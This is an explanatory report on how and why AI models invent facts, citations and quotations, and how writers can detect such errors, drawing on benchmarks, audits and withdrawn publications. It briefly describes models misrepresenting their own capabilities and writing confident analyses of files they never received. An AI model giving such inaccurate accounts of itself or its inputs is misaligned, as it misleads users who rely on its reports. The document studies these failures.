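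### Obscure facts are riskier than fictitious ones

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions. Some were about things that don't exist, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models often declined to answer when a paper or artwork was fictitious, but were more likely to give a wrong answer when it was real but obscure.

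The proposed explanation is that the training text contains no trace of a fictitious paper but a few traces of an obscure one, which are enough to make guessing worthwhile under the grading rules that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

Search should be most useful for local history, minor figures and specialist papers, where a model has heard of the subject but knows little about it. However, many applications let the model decide when to search, and it might not search if the subject seems vaguely familiar. It is safer to ask for a search explicitly.

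### Why other tests give much lower error rates

Failure rates of 30% or 50% don't match most people's experience of these tools, and other tests give much better results. Search very nearly solves the problem for single, well-documented facts. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% correctly. Fan and colleagues regard that as close to the maximum, because about 3% of the answers in the test's answer key are wrong.

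Everyday use falls in between. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For the older model o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The GPT-5-thinking responses contained about seven correct claims each, so they were short compared with an article.

The two kinds of test also count different errors. OpenAI counted false claims, while HalluHard fails any claim that its citation doesn't support, even if the claim is true. That difference may not matter much in conversation, but readers of a report for funders or an academic paper expect to find the claim in the source.

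Newer models make fewer factual errors, though how many fewer is uncertain. The HalluHard results are for models from late 2025. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which people had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged error. The improvement was largest at settings where the model answers quickly with little reasoning.

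OpenAI's launch announcement lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scores 4.2% and Sol 12.2% (lower is better). The benchmark appears among the alignment tests, and the ratio of nearly three to one matches the announcement's claim that Astra is a third as likely to misrepresent its own capabilities. It therefore seems to measure false claims about what the model can do, such as having a tool that it lacks, and is poor evidence about the accuracy of a cited article.

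### A newsroom test with 300 documents

Many writers want a model to work only from a fixed set of documents, without searching the web. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three tools on this kind of task. They gathered 300 documents about the legal battle over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. The collection is about what a reporter might gather for a small or medium-sized investigation.

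ChatGPT, running GPT-5, fetched passages from files uploaded to a project. NotebookLM, a Google product for answering questions about supplied documents, also fetched passages and added citations to its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead received every document in full, about 923,000 tokens for the whole collection.

The researchers wrote five queries, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point request about particular court cases. They ran each query with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. This gave 15 responses each from Gemini and NotebookLM and 10 from ChatGPT. One of the researchers went through all 40 responses sentence by sentence.

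Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT (4 of 10 responses) and Gemini (6 of 15), and 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15). The paper's text attaches the ChatGPT and Gemini counts to the wrong tools. Faulty responses averaged four hallucinations each from Gemini, three from NotebookLM and 1.5 from ChatGPT, or about 36 in total. The researcher rated half of these hallucinations moderate and 14% alarming, the most serious grade.

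Hagar and colleagues think that NotebookLM did better because it has to cite its sources. They recommend that newsrooms choose tools that enforce attribution, or require a marker for the supporting passage after every claim. The explanation is reasonable, but the samples are small. If NotebookLM and Gemini were equally reliable, chance alone would give NotebookLM a lead this large about one time in nine. The tools also ran different models, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of citations from other differences between the tools.

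Retrieval alone wasn't enough to stop hallucinations, because ChatGPT used it and hallucinated at the same rate as Gemini, which didn't use retrieval. Giving Gemini the full text didn't prevent errors either. On the most specific query, which depended on two documents that were in every sample, both tools hallucinated no matter how many other documents they had.

### Overconfident interpretation

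Most of the errors were interpretations that the documents didn't support. Very few involved invented names or numbers, though the researchers found several made-up quotations and an acronym expanded incorrectly.

Some of these inventions described the documents themselves. A tool would state, without evidence in the text, that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a court filing was meant for lawyers. In a more serious case, ChatGPT presented a possible TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the document it cited.

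Other errors left out who had made a claim, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok, and a source's worries, quoted in a news article, became the tool's own assertions. Even where a tool hedged by writing that something "is seen as" a threat, it left out who saw it that way.

For a reporter, leaving out who made a claim matters as much as leaving out the hedge, because readers judge a claim partly by its source. The breakfast charity could have the same problem. If a head teacher told the evaluators that pupils seemed calmer, a draft might say that breakfast clubs improve behaviour and cite the evaluation. Someone checking in a hurry would accept the citation, because it leads to a real page about behaviour.

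Retrieval is also unlikely to prevent this kind of error, because the software has already found the right passage and the model makes the mistake when restating it. Fetching more passages would not help, but asking the model to name the speaker in the sentence might, and it would at least make an omission easier to see. Anyone checking the draft needs to ask whether the document argues the point or only mentions the topic, and who in the document makes the claim.

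### Whole articles and research reports

Several AI companies offer "deep research" tools that turn one request into a long report with citations. A typical tool splits the question into parts, runs many searches, takes notes on the results and writes from the notes. Each search carries the risks already described, and the note-taking adds another, because a qualification left out of the notes won't reach the report.

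The HalluHard research questions resemble this work in some ways, because they require long answers with a citation for each claim, and the judge consults the full sources. At the rates that Fan and colleagues measured with search, a report with 40 cited claims would contain about 12 content failures if Claude Opus 4.5 wrote it and about 21 if GPT-5.2 did. Either report would also have about three references that don't exist or are wrong in some detail. A current model in a tool that searches for longer should do better, and most reports cover easier topics than HalluHard does.

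Fan and colleagues expect more computing time and better reading of the sources to reduce content failures. Having a model reason more from memory is less promising. On the legal questions without search, raising Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high increased the number of different works it cited from 734 to 1,073, but its failure rate fell only from 46.2% to 44.8%. Because the answers contained more claims, the number of failures among those checked rose from about 550 to 650. A report with a longer bibliography can therefore look more thorough but contain more errors for the writer to find.

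### Which writing jobs benefit

Search helps most when the writer supplies no material, such as when asking for an article on the history of canals. A model working from memory may well invent its sources. With search, nearly all of the sources will exist, and dates and names that many websites repeat will usually be right. The remaining risk is mainly in sentences that explain causes or summarise a historian's argument, particularly if the model could not open the PDF containing the historian's work.

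Retrieval makes sense for a briefing based on supplied documents mainly when the documents won't fit in the context window. A writer with three short reports can avoid the splitting and ranking by giving the model the complete text. The model may still overstate what it has read, as Gemini's errors in the newsroom test suggest.

Web search helps little with fiction, because the web has no record of a harbourmaster the writer invented. Searching the manuscript can help, but the passages most similar to a request aren't always the ones a new scene needs. If the writer asks for a storm at sea, the search might return every earlier storm and miss the line in chapter 2 that says the harbourmaster cannot swim.

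Web search and retrieval help least with revision. A search can confirm that a breakfast costs £1.85, but it doesn't stop the model from distorting the rest of the paragraph. The model wasn't missing any fact that a search could have supplied when it changed "should consider extending" to "should extend" in the charity's shortened report. Cutting for length may also encourage attribution drift, because "according to the head teacher" is an easy phrase to remove.

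## How often do inventions reach print, and which checks catch them?

Writers correct some of a model's inventions before publishing. The best evidence on how many they miss comes from scientific papers, because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. By August 2025, roughly one reference in 370 in biomedical journal articles was probably an AI invention, and the figure was one in 52 in one large collection of social science papers. A database search that takes about a second would have flagged most of these. Catching a real source that doesn't support the text takes far longer, because someone has to read the source.

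### Counting works that don't exist

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three of them host preprints, which are papers that researchers make public before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (the social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds articles from peer-reviewed biomedical journals, and the team sampled a random 10% of its recent articles.

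The researchers looked only for titles that don't exist. Their software extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in an index built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two large catalogues of research. That search matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest pointed to non-academic sources or had titles the software had misread. The team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove references that were probably not academic, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

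Not all the references still unmatched at the end were fake. Papers written before ChatGPT also had unmatched references, because of formatting problems or works that the catalogues don't cover. The share of unmatched references stayed fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as the ordinary error rate and count only the excess as hallucination. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 references had no match before 2023 and 14 have none now. About four of the 14 are probably inventions, but the method can't identify which four, so it gives an estimate for a whole collection but no evidence against any particular author.

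The estimate assumes that the ordinary error rate has not changed. Part of the rise could come from researchers citing more obscure works, but this is unlikely to explain much of it, because unmatched references are more common in papers whose abstracts show statistical signs of AI-assisted writing. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and estimated hallucination is 0.44.

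The method also undercounts, because it misses citations that give a real title with the wrong authors, year or journal, and invented titles that several papers have copied.

### Many papers with a few inventions each

The table gives the estimates for August 2025. The last two columns show how much the share of papers with unmatched references has grown, in percentage points.

| Collection | Invented references | Number that month | Growth in papers with up to 10% unmatched | Growth in papers with at least half unmatched |
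|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. At SSRN's rate, a list of 50 references would contain about one invented reference on average. At PubMed Central's rate, seven such lists together would contain about one on average.

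Papers in which most references are fake account for little of the growth. Zhao and colleagues think that models supply a mix of real and invented references and that authors accept some without checking them. Spot checks are unreliable when only a few references are fake. If two of a paper's 50 references are invented, an editor who looks up five at random will miss both about 81% of the time.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, around 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers suggest that tools which search the web and add citations automatically may be responsible. Search prevented most reference failures in the HalluHard results, but a tool that makes fewer errors per reference can still increase the total number of errors if it leads many more authors to accept references from a model.

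Suspect references were more common in papers by less experienced researchers and smaller teams. On arXiv, last-named authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers. The invented references tended to name eminent researchers. Where the names matched real people, those people had 69% more publications than the authors in comparable genuine references, so a well-known name is no reassurance that the work exists.

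### What moderators, editors and reviewers missed

ArXiv's moderators, with help from automated tools, screen papers before they appear. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they were probably rejecting careless papers for other reasons. An estimated 78.8% of invented references still passed moderation.

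Peer review removed few of the rest. The researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central, where 85.3% of the invented references remained. The most influential tenth of journals had markedly lower rates and the least influential tenth had markedly higher ones, but the journals in between showed no clear trend.

Conference reviewers have missed invented citations too. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero had found them in at least 53 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, although at least three reviewers had read each paper. Some combined parts of several real papers. In others, the model had apparently started from a real paper and guessed an author's first name from the initials. GPTZero sells software that looks for such errors, so it has an interest in finding many, but the result agrees with the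 larger audit. Reviewers mostly read for the argument and have no reason to look up a plausible title.

Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in government reports, court filings and journalism, where catalogues and citation rules are weaker than in science, but they didn't measure this. Individual cases show that the problem occurs in these fields. In an April 2026 court filing, for example, a leading American law firm acknowledged AI errors.

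One well-documented government case is South Africa's draft national AI policy, which the Cabinet approved and the communications ministry published for comment on 10 April 2026. Two weeks later, the news outlet News24 found that several of the journals the draft cited were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) put the share of fictitious academic references at 10% or more.

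The minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources and withdrew the policy on 26 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). In Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), he calls AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation". Whitehead's *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (2026), which takes its title from Malatsi's later account of what went wrong, reports that the new draft has been delayed to March 2027; looking up every reference would have taken a small fraction of that time.

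### What a lookup can catch

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested lookups on a large scale, along with some less resource-intensive alternatives. The study prompted ten models, mostly small or mid-sized and all without web search, on about 100 topics in four fields. Some prompts asked for the classic papers on a topic, some asked for recent papers, and others told the model to choose from a supplied list. The models produced 69,557 references, and software searched for each one in three catalogues. The median time per reference was 1.2 seconds, so checking a list of 50 would take about a minute.

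The software scored each possible match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the similarity of the titles, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. It calculated title similarity by dividing the number of words the titles shared by the number of distinct words across the two titles. A score of 80 or more confirmed the reference.

For example, a model might change one word in an eight-word title and get everything else right. The two titles share seven of their nine distinct words, so the score is 60 × 7/9 + 20 + 20, or about 87, and the reference passes. If the model changes three words, the titles share five of 11, the score falls to about 67, and the reference fails, although a person would probably recognise the paper.

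By this strict standard, 42% of the references failed, but more than half of the failures scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references in that range, and 71 turned out to be real. Counting the whole range as real lowers the overall failure rate to 17%. Only about 2.5% of all the references resembled nothing in the catalogues. Most of the faulty references were garbled versions of real ones, as Niimi also found. A lookup helps with these too, because it gives the writer the correct details.

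Failure rates varied widely between models. GPT-5-mini had the lowest, 11.4% by the strict standard and 9.3% by the looser one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest strict rate, 56.8%, and Kimi K2.5 had the highest looser rate, 23.8%. Newer models weren't always better. OpenAI's strict rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini also gave about half as many references as most of the others, which fits its frequent abstentions on SimpleQA. Naser did not test the most capable models of the time.

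The strict failure rate was 26.6% for AI and language technology, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser attributes the differences to how well the training data covers each field, since AI researchers put most of their work online for free and engineers publish more of theirs in subscription journals. Requests for recent papers failed 74.1% of the time, compared with 55.0% for classics. Both rates are well above the overall 42%, apparently because the overall figure includes prompts with a supplied list. A writer who asks a model to recall papers from memory can expect a higher failure rate than the headline figures.

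In another 3,030 responses, the models were told to explain the same topics without citing anything, and none of the responses contained a formal citation. This shows that models reliably follow such an instruction, but it isn't enough to support Naser's conclusion that models invent references because people ask for them. A writer can ask for a draft without references and then add works that they have read. The draft may still contain false claims, but no invented sources will make them look well supported.

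Lookups may also become less reliable over time. Google Scholar lists some works only because they appear in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries with no real publication behind them. Finding a title there is weaker evidence that a work exists than opening the paper or its page on the publisher's website.

### Asking several models, or the same one again

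Different models seldom invent the same title, so agreement between them is evidence that a work exists. In Naser's data, 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave had a confirmed match, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Repeating a prompt with the same model worked nearly as well. Of the references that a model gave in only one of three runs, 28.6% had a confirmed match, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in at least two.

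These figures probably overstate how well the method works. If they include the prompts that supplied a list of papers, some of the agreement came from models choosing among the same real papers. Related models also have more in common, so agreement between GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different companies.

Checking whether models agree also favours famous works. About one in six of the titles that only one model gave was real, and a writer who kept only the shared titles would lose these. In a literature review, the lost titles might include the specialist papers the writer most needed to find. A catalogue search is quicker than questioning three models and gives more direct evidence, so agreement is mainly useful for choosing which references to look up first.

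Naser also trained a classifier to spot bad references from their text alone, using 27 features such as the length of the title and the number of authors. References that failed the lookup tended to name fewer authors, and 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of the confirmed ones. Given one failed and one confirmed reference at random, the classifier gave the failed one a higher suspicion score 87.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For references from models not in its training data, the average was 83.4%, with a low of 67.2% for Kimi K2.5.

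A publisher with thousands of manuscripts could use the classifier to reduce lookups, by 40% to 60% in Naser's estimate. It would be little help with a single report, where looking up every reference takes a minute. Because many of the "bad" references in its training data were real papers with garbled details, a high score doesn't mean a work is fictitious.

### When the source exists but doesn't support the text

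A lookup compares a reference with a catalogue record. It does not check whether the work supports the sentence that cites it, so it cannot detect a content failure. Checking whether models agree on a title has the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues consider content failures more common than invented titles and much harder to detect.

A withdrawn October 2025 report by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG contains some clear examples. It described how organisations around the world were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. In June 2026, four of those organisations told the Financial Times that the descriptions were wrong or misleading. According to International Accounting Bulletin, the bank UBS called the claims about its agents "factually incorrect" and Swiss Federal Railways called those about its agents "not accurate". Transport for London used the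 word "misleading", and a spokesperson for NHS Greater Manchester said the text didn't really match the press release it seemed to rely on.

KPMG removed the report (see also Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*) and began to review how its staff had produced it. The report had been online for about eight months. A KPMG spokesperson told the Financial Times that the firm expects its people to validate content and verify sources when they use AI, according to Going Concern, an accounting news site. EY, another large accounting firm, had withdrawn a report a month earlier after similar allegations.

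The rest of the case against KPMG comes from GPTZero, whose investigators judge in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately identify a real source. They matched another 28 to sources despite wrong titles or other errors, and could not trace the remaining 12. They suspect that an AI research tool produced the citations and much of the text, because the errors are typical of language models and too regular to be a person's. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) treats both the tool and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. GPTZero concedes that consulting firms use a shortened citation style that makes sources hard to match.

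The investigators then compared the 33 sources they could trace with the passages in the report that cited them. They concluded that 12 supported the text, seven supported part of it and 14 did not support it. Looking up the citations would not have reliably shown which sources supported the text. Only one of the five accurate citations was to a source that fully supported it, and six of the 12 supporting sources were cited with details so wrong that GPTZero had classed the citations as hallucinations.

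These are one company's judgements about a few dozen citations, and GPTZero didn't try to verify every claim. KPMG's report cited a real magazine article about UBS and Microsoft, with the right title, but GPTZero found that the article doesn't describe AI agents. UBS itself also rejected the report's claims, so this example doesn't rest on GPTZero's judgement alone. Another passage credited a Japanese railway company with AI agents that recommend trips and predict disruptions. The closest match for the cited source is a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

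### Quotations that changed during editing

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effect on what people believe, came out in May 2026. Five days later, a New York Times reporter asked for the source of a quotation the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American defence research agency. Within two days the newspaper reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) writes that 26 quotations failed scrutiny. The book has more than 400 citations and had been through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

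Rosenbaum used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements. The editors and proofreaders challenged citations, and obvious errors such as dead links and false document identifiers were easy to catch. The quotations that got past them were the ones that read well, including one attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher that she never said.

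Rosenbaum says some of the errors arose when AI "fixed" genuine quotations during editing. An author has an obvious interest in that explanation, and it would be hard to prove without the successive drafts. But it is plausible, because a model asked to improve a paragraph may also reword the quotations in it. If it is right, quotations need checking both when they first go into the manuscript and in the final version, because later edits can alter them.

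Checking a quotation can be quick if the original text is available, because software can search an interview transcript or an article for the exact words and report any difference. A quotation with no traceable original, like the one from the anonymous researcher, should fail automatically. A catalogue of publications would not have helped here, since Swisher is a real person and a quotation from an interview may have no published source.

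### Checking the claims themselves

Claim checkers are programs that try to judge whether a source supports a claim. HalluHard's judge, for example, agreed with human checkers on about 88% of its content verdicts.

A checker's usefulness depends on how many of the claims are wrong. Suppose a report has 100 cited claims, ten of them aren't supported by their sources, and the checker judges 88% of both good and bad claims correctly. It will flag about nine of the ten bad claims and 11 of the 90 good ones. The writer then has about 20 claims to check instead of 100, but one bad claim gets through. If only two claims are bad, the checker still flags about 12 good ones, so most of its warnings are false. Better models could make fewer bad claims, which would make a larger share of the warnings false, and a writer who keeps finding false warnings may stop reading them.

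Small models can do some of this checking, though the evidence is weak. In *Quantifying Contextual Hallucinations in NLP Research Papers*, Hossain, Mokarrama and Alhoori used two small models in five configurations to judge whether paragraphs in research papers were consistent with the papers' own abstracts. The majority verdict agreed with human judgement on 85 of 100 examples. The researchers created inconsistent paragraphs for training by inserting irrelevant or misleading sentences. A system trained this way may detect a sentence that doesn't belong but miss a changed number, such as nine schools becoming 14. It also doesn't check claims against outside sources.

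The two students who tested HalluHard's judge needed about five minutes to check each claim by hand. At that rate, checking a report with 100 cited claims would take more than eight hours, while checking only the 20 or so that a claim checker flagged would take less than two. People who know the subject or already have the sources open would presumably be faster. Long legal documents and books would take longer, particularly if the citation gives no page number.

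Some claims are quicker to check with the people they describe. The Financial Times could learn from UBS that KPMG's passage about the bank was wrong, without tracing KPMG's garbled citations. Rosenbaum confirmed Swisher's corrected quotation for the new edition by text message.

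## Why do models lose track of text they have been given?

When a model fails to use text the writer supplied, either the text was missing from the context window or it was there but had too little effect on the output. Missing text is mainly a software problem, and supplying the text again usually solves it. The second problem is harder to fix. The best current models can find one passage among several hundred thousand words, but they are less reliable at telling similar passages apart, combining scattered facts or applying a rule on every page.

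### When the text never arrived

A file upload can fail without any error message. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents an essay by Claude that lists the usual causes. The file may not transfer, a scanned PDF may contain only pictures of its pages, software may cut the text off at a token limit, or a link may lead to a login page. The model still has the request, the filename and a general idea of what such documents contain, which is enough for it to write a plausible summary of a report it never received.

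Newer models do this less often. The essay cites OpenAI tests that removed the images from prompts. The model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes it as less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs".

In OpenAI's tests, the images were missing entirely. A partial loss is probably harder to detect, because a 60-page report that stops at page 40 still looks like a report. The same is probably true when an application fetches only a few passages from a long file or replaces the start of a conversation with a summary.

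Asking a model to quote exact words from a file is a better check than asking whether it has read the whole file, since it may answer yes either way. If a briefing leaves out a warning on page 52 of a report, the writer can copy a distinctive phrase from just before the warning and ask the model to quote the next sentence. The model is very unlikely to guess that sentence word for word, so an exact quotation shows that it has access to the page. Repeating the test on other pages, or in a new chat, helps locate the fault.

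| What the writer finds | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot quote any page, even in a new chat | The upload failed, or the file is a scan without text | Paste in the text |
| It quotes early pages but not late ones | Truncation | Supply the rest separately |
| It quotes the main text but not footnotes or tables | The software extracted only part of the file | Paste in what is missing |
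| It quoted a passage earlier in the chat but no longer can | The application dropped or compacted older text | Supply the passage again |
| It quotes a passage that its draft overlooked | Partial retrieval, or a failure to use text that was present | Put the passage next to the request |

A model may overlook a passage when writing a draft but quote it when asked, either because the passage wasn't in the context window during drafting or because the model failed to use it. The quotation test can't always separate these causes, since an application that searches files may have fetched the passage only after the writer asked about it. If the application puts the whole document in the context window, the model had the passage and failed to use it.

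### Attention has a fixed total to share

Language models use a calculation called attention to determine how much each token in the context contributes to the next one. At each step, the model computes a list of numbers called a query. Every token in the context has a list called a key, which the model compares with the query, and another called a value, which carries the token's information. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score, much as retrieval software scores a passage against a request. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

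weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_N))

Here s_i is the score of token i, N is the number of tokens, and e is about 2.718. The weights always add up to 1. The model combines the values in proportion to their weights, so a token with a weight near 0 contributes almost nothing.

If one relevant token scores 8 and n irrelevant tokens score 0 each, the relevant token's weight is e^8/(e^8 + n), since e^0 is 1. The value of e^8 is about 2,981.

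| Irrelevant tokens (n) | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 |

The relevant token's score is the same in every row, but more tokens share the total weight of 1, an effect called attention dilution. Training can offset this by widening the gap between scores. With a lead of 12.6 instead of 8, the relevant token would again have a weight of 0.75 among 100,000 others. Keeping that weight requires an extra 2.3 points (the natural logarithm of 10) for each tenfold increase in irrelevant text.

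Distractors, which are tokens that resemble the relevant one, lower its weight far more than irrelevant tokens do. Adding ten distractors that score 7 each to the case with 1,000 irrelevant tokens reduces the relevant token's weight from 0.75 to 0.20. Each distractor has as much effect as e^7, or about 1,097, irrelevant tokens, so the ten together equal nearly 11,000.

Real models calculate attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, and repeat this over dozens of layers. One head may pick up a detail that the others miss, and later layers can use information that earlier ones have gathered. So although the example shows how extra text can weaken a detail's influence, it can't be used to predict how often a model will get the detail right.

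### The weak middle

The best-known evidence that position matters is *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They asked models questions about a set of documents and varied where the relevant information appeared. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when the information was at the beginning or end of the context and markedly lower when it was in the middle.

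*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that a model may need the middle of a text even if it uses that part poorly. Some software developers mistakenly concluded that the middle is the best part to cut when a text is too long, but this removes passages that the model might have used.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) traces the weakness to the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so text at the beginning feeds into everything that follows and reaches the end of the context by many indirect routes. The most recent text has a direct route, because each layer passes a token's own information on to the next layer. Text in the middle has no direct route and fewer indirect routes than text at the beginning.

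That paper calls the weak middle a "structural inevitability", which goes further than its evidence. The measurements cover the first 100 steps of training a very small model, and show how strongly its output depended on each part of a 2,048-token input. The dip in the middle deepened over those steps, but full training runs for far longer. The paper leaves open whether special training could close the gap.

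*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) suggests that training can at least reduce the trouble models have with facts in the middle of long inputs. The researchers hid a fact in long inputs and measured how well a partly trained model, Hunyuan-A13B, predicted the answer. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model did worst when the fact was between 30% and 80% of the way through. Further training on long texts greatly reduced this weakness.

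Recent tests still find position effects, but not in every task. *MGAL* (2026) tests models on long documents in several languages. Accuracy on word-level and paragraph-level tasks was lowest in the middle of the document, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence. Closer analysis suggested that they were relying on repeated words and simple connectors instead of the sentence's role in the paragraph. A good score for the middle of a document may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model has followed the argument.

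### Similar text is worse than more text

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on position. The researchers placed a school-level maths problem either in the middle of the context or at the end. They varied the length of the surrounding text and filled it with other maths problems with worked solutions, similar problems without answers, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. They tested nine models, four of them recent flagship releases from Chinese companies, with 50 problems in each condition.

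The table shows the four newer models' accuracy with the problem at the end of the prompt, then with it in the middle. The prompts for the two columns differ in length as well as filler.

| Model | 64,000 tokens of worked solutions | 8,000 tokens of unanswered problems |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% |
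| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% |

Three of the four models handled a long context full of worked solutions with almost no loss. All four did much worse with about 6,000 words of unanswered problems, a length shorter than many book chapters. The size of a model's context window is therefore a poor guide to whether it will keep to the right passage.

The older models' mistakes help to explain why. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of their wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models could evidently do the maths. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of position from the effect of confusing one problem with another. If a prompt contains dozens of unanswered questions, it may also be less clear which one the user wants answered.

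At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within four points of their normal accuracy. Repeating the problem within the middle helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. At 64,000 tokens, the extra copy at the end fully restored the accuracy of two of the four older models tested but left the other two 10 and 12 points short. Zhang and colleagues present the copy as a way to diagnose the fault and warn against treating it as a practical fix. Still, a writer who pastes in a chapter loses nothing by putting the request after it, especially if the chapter is full of editors' queries that look like requests.

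Their results with unrelated prose come closest to isolating the effect of length. With the problem in the middle, three of the five older models stayed within four points of their end-of-context accuracy at every length. A fourth fell by 14 points at 64,000 tokens, though that could be chance. Only the smallest, Qwen 2.5-7B, clearly got worse, by 4 points at 8,000 tokens and about 30 at both 32,000 and 64,000. So length alone can reduce accuracy, but for most of these models the content of the extra text mattered more.

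In a writing project, almost all the extra text is related to the passage the model needs. Chapters share characters and settings, and successive drafts share most of their sentences. When a conversation contains six copies of a manuscript, the model can easily confuse the other five with the one it needs. For example, it may use "14 schools" from an old draft when the current one says "16". Starting a new chat with only the current version removes the outdated figure.

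### Invented facts in a Balzac story

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested models on text that is more like a manuscript. They used software to condense Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories of about 2 million tokens, to different lengths. They then inserted invented facts about the characters, so a model could not answer from its memory of Balzac. Each quiz had 30 questions, some asking for facts stated in the text, some requiring an inference from those facts, and others checking whether the model would invent an answer.

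They tested four cheaper models with two prompts. Both told the model to answer from the story and to make only inferences the text directly supports. The stricter prompt also said "Don't make it up" and told the model to reply that the information was not mentioned if the story didn't contain it. The table shows the results with the context window full and all the inserted facts in one paragraph. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary prompt first, then the stricter one.

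| Model | Window (tokens) | Stated facts found | Correct inferences | Inventions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

The stricter prompt made ChatGPT-5-mini invent less, but it also made the model label facts as missing when they were in the story. Its score rose 17 points on avoiding inventions but fell 17 on stated facts and 20 on inferences. The other three models barely changed.

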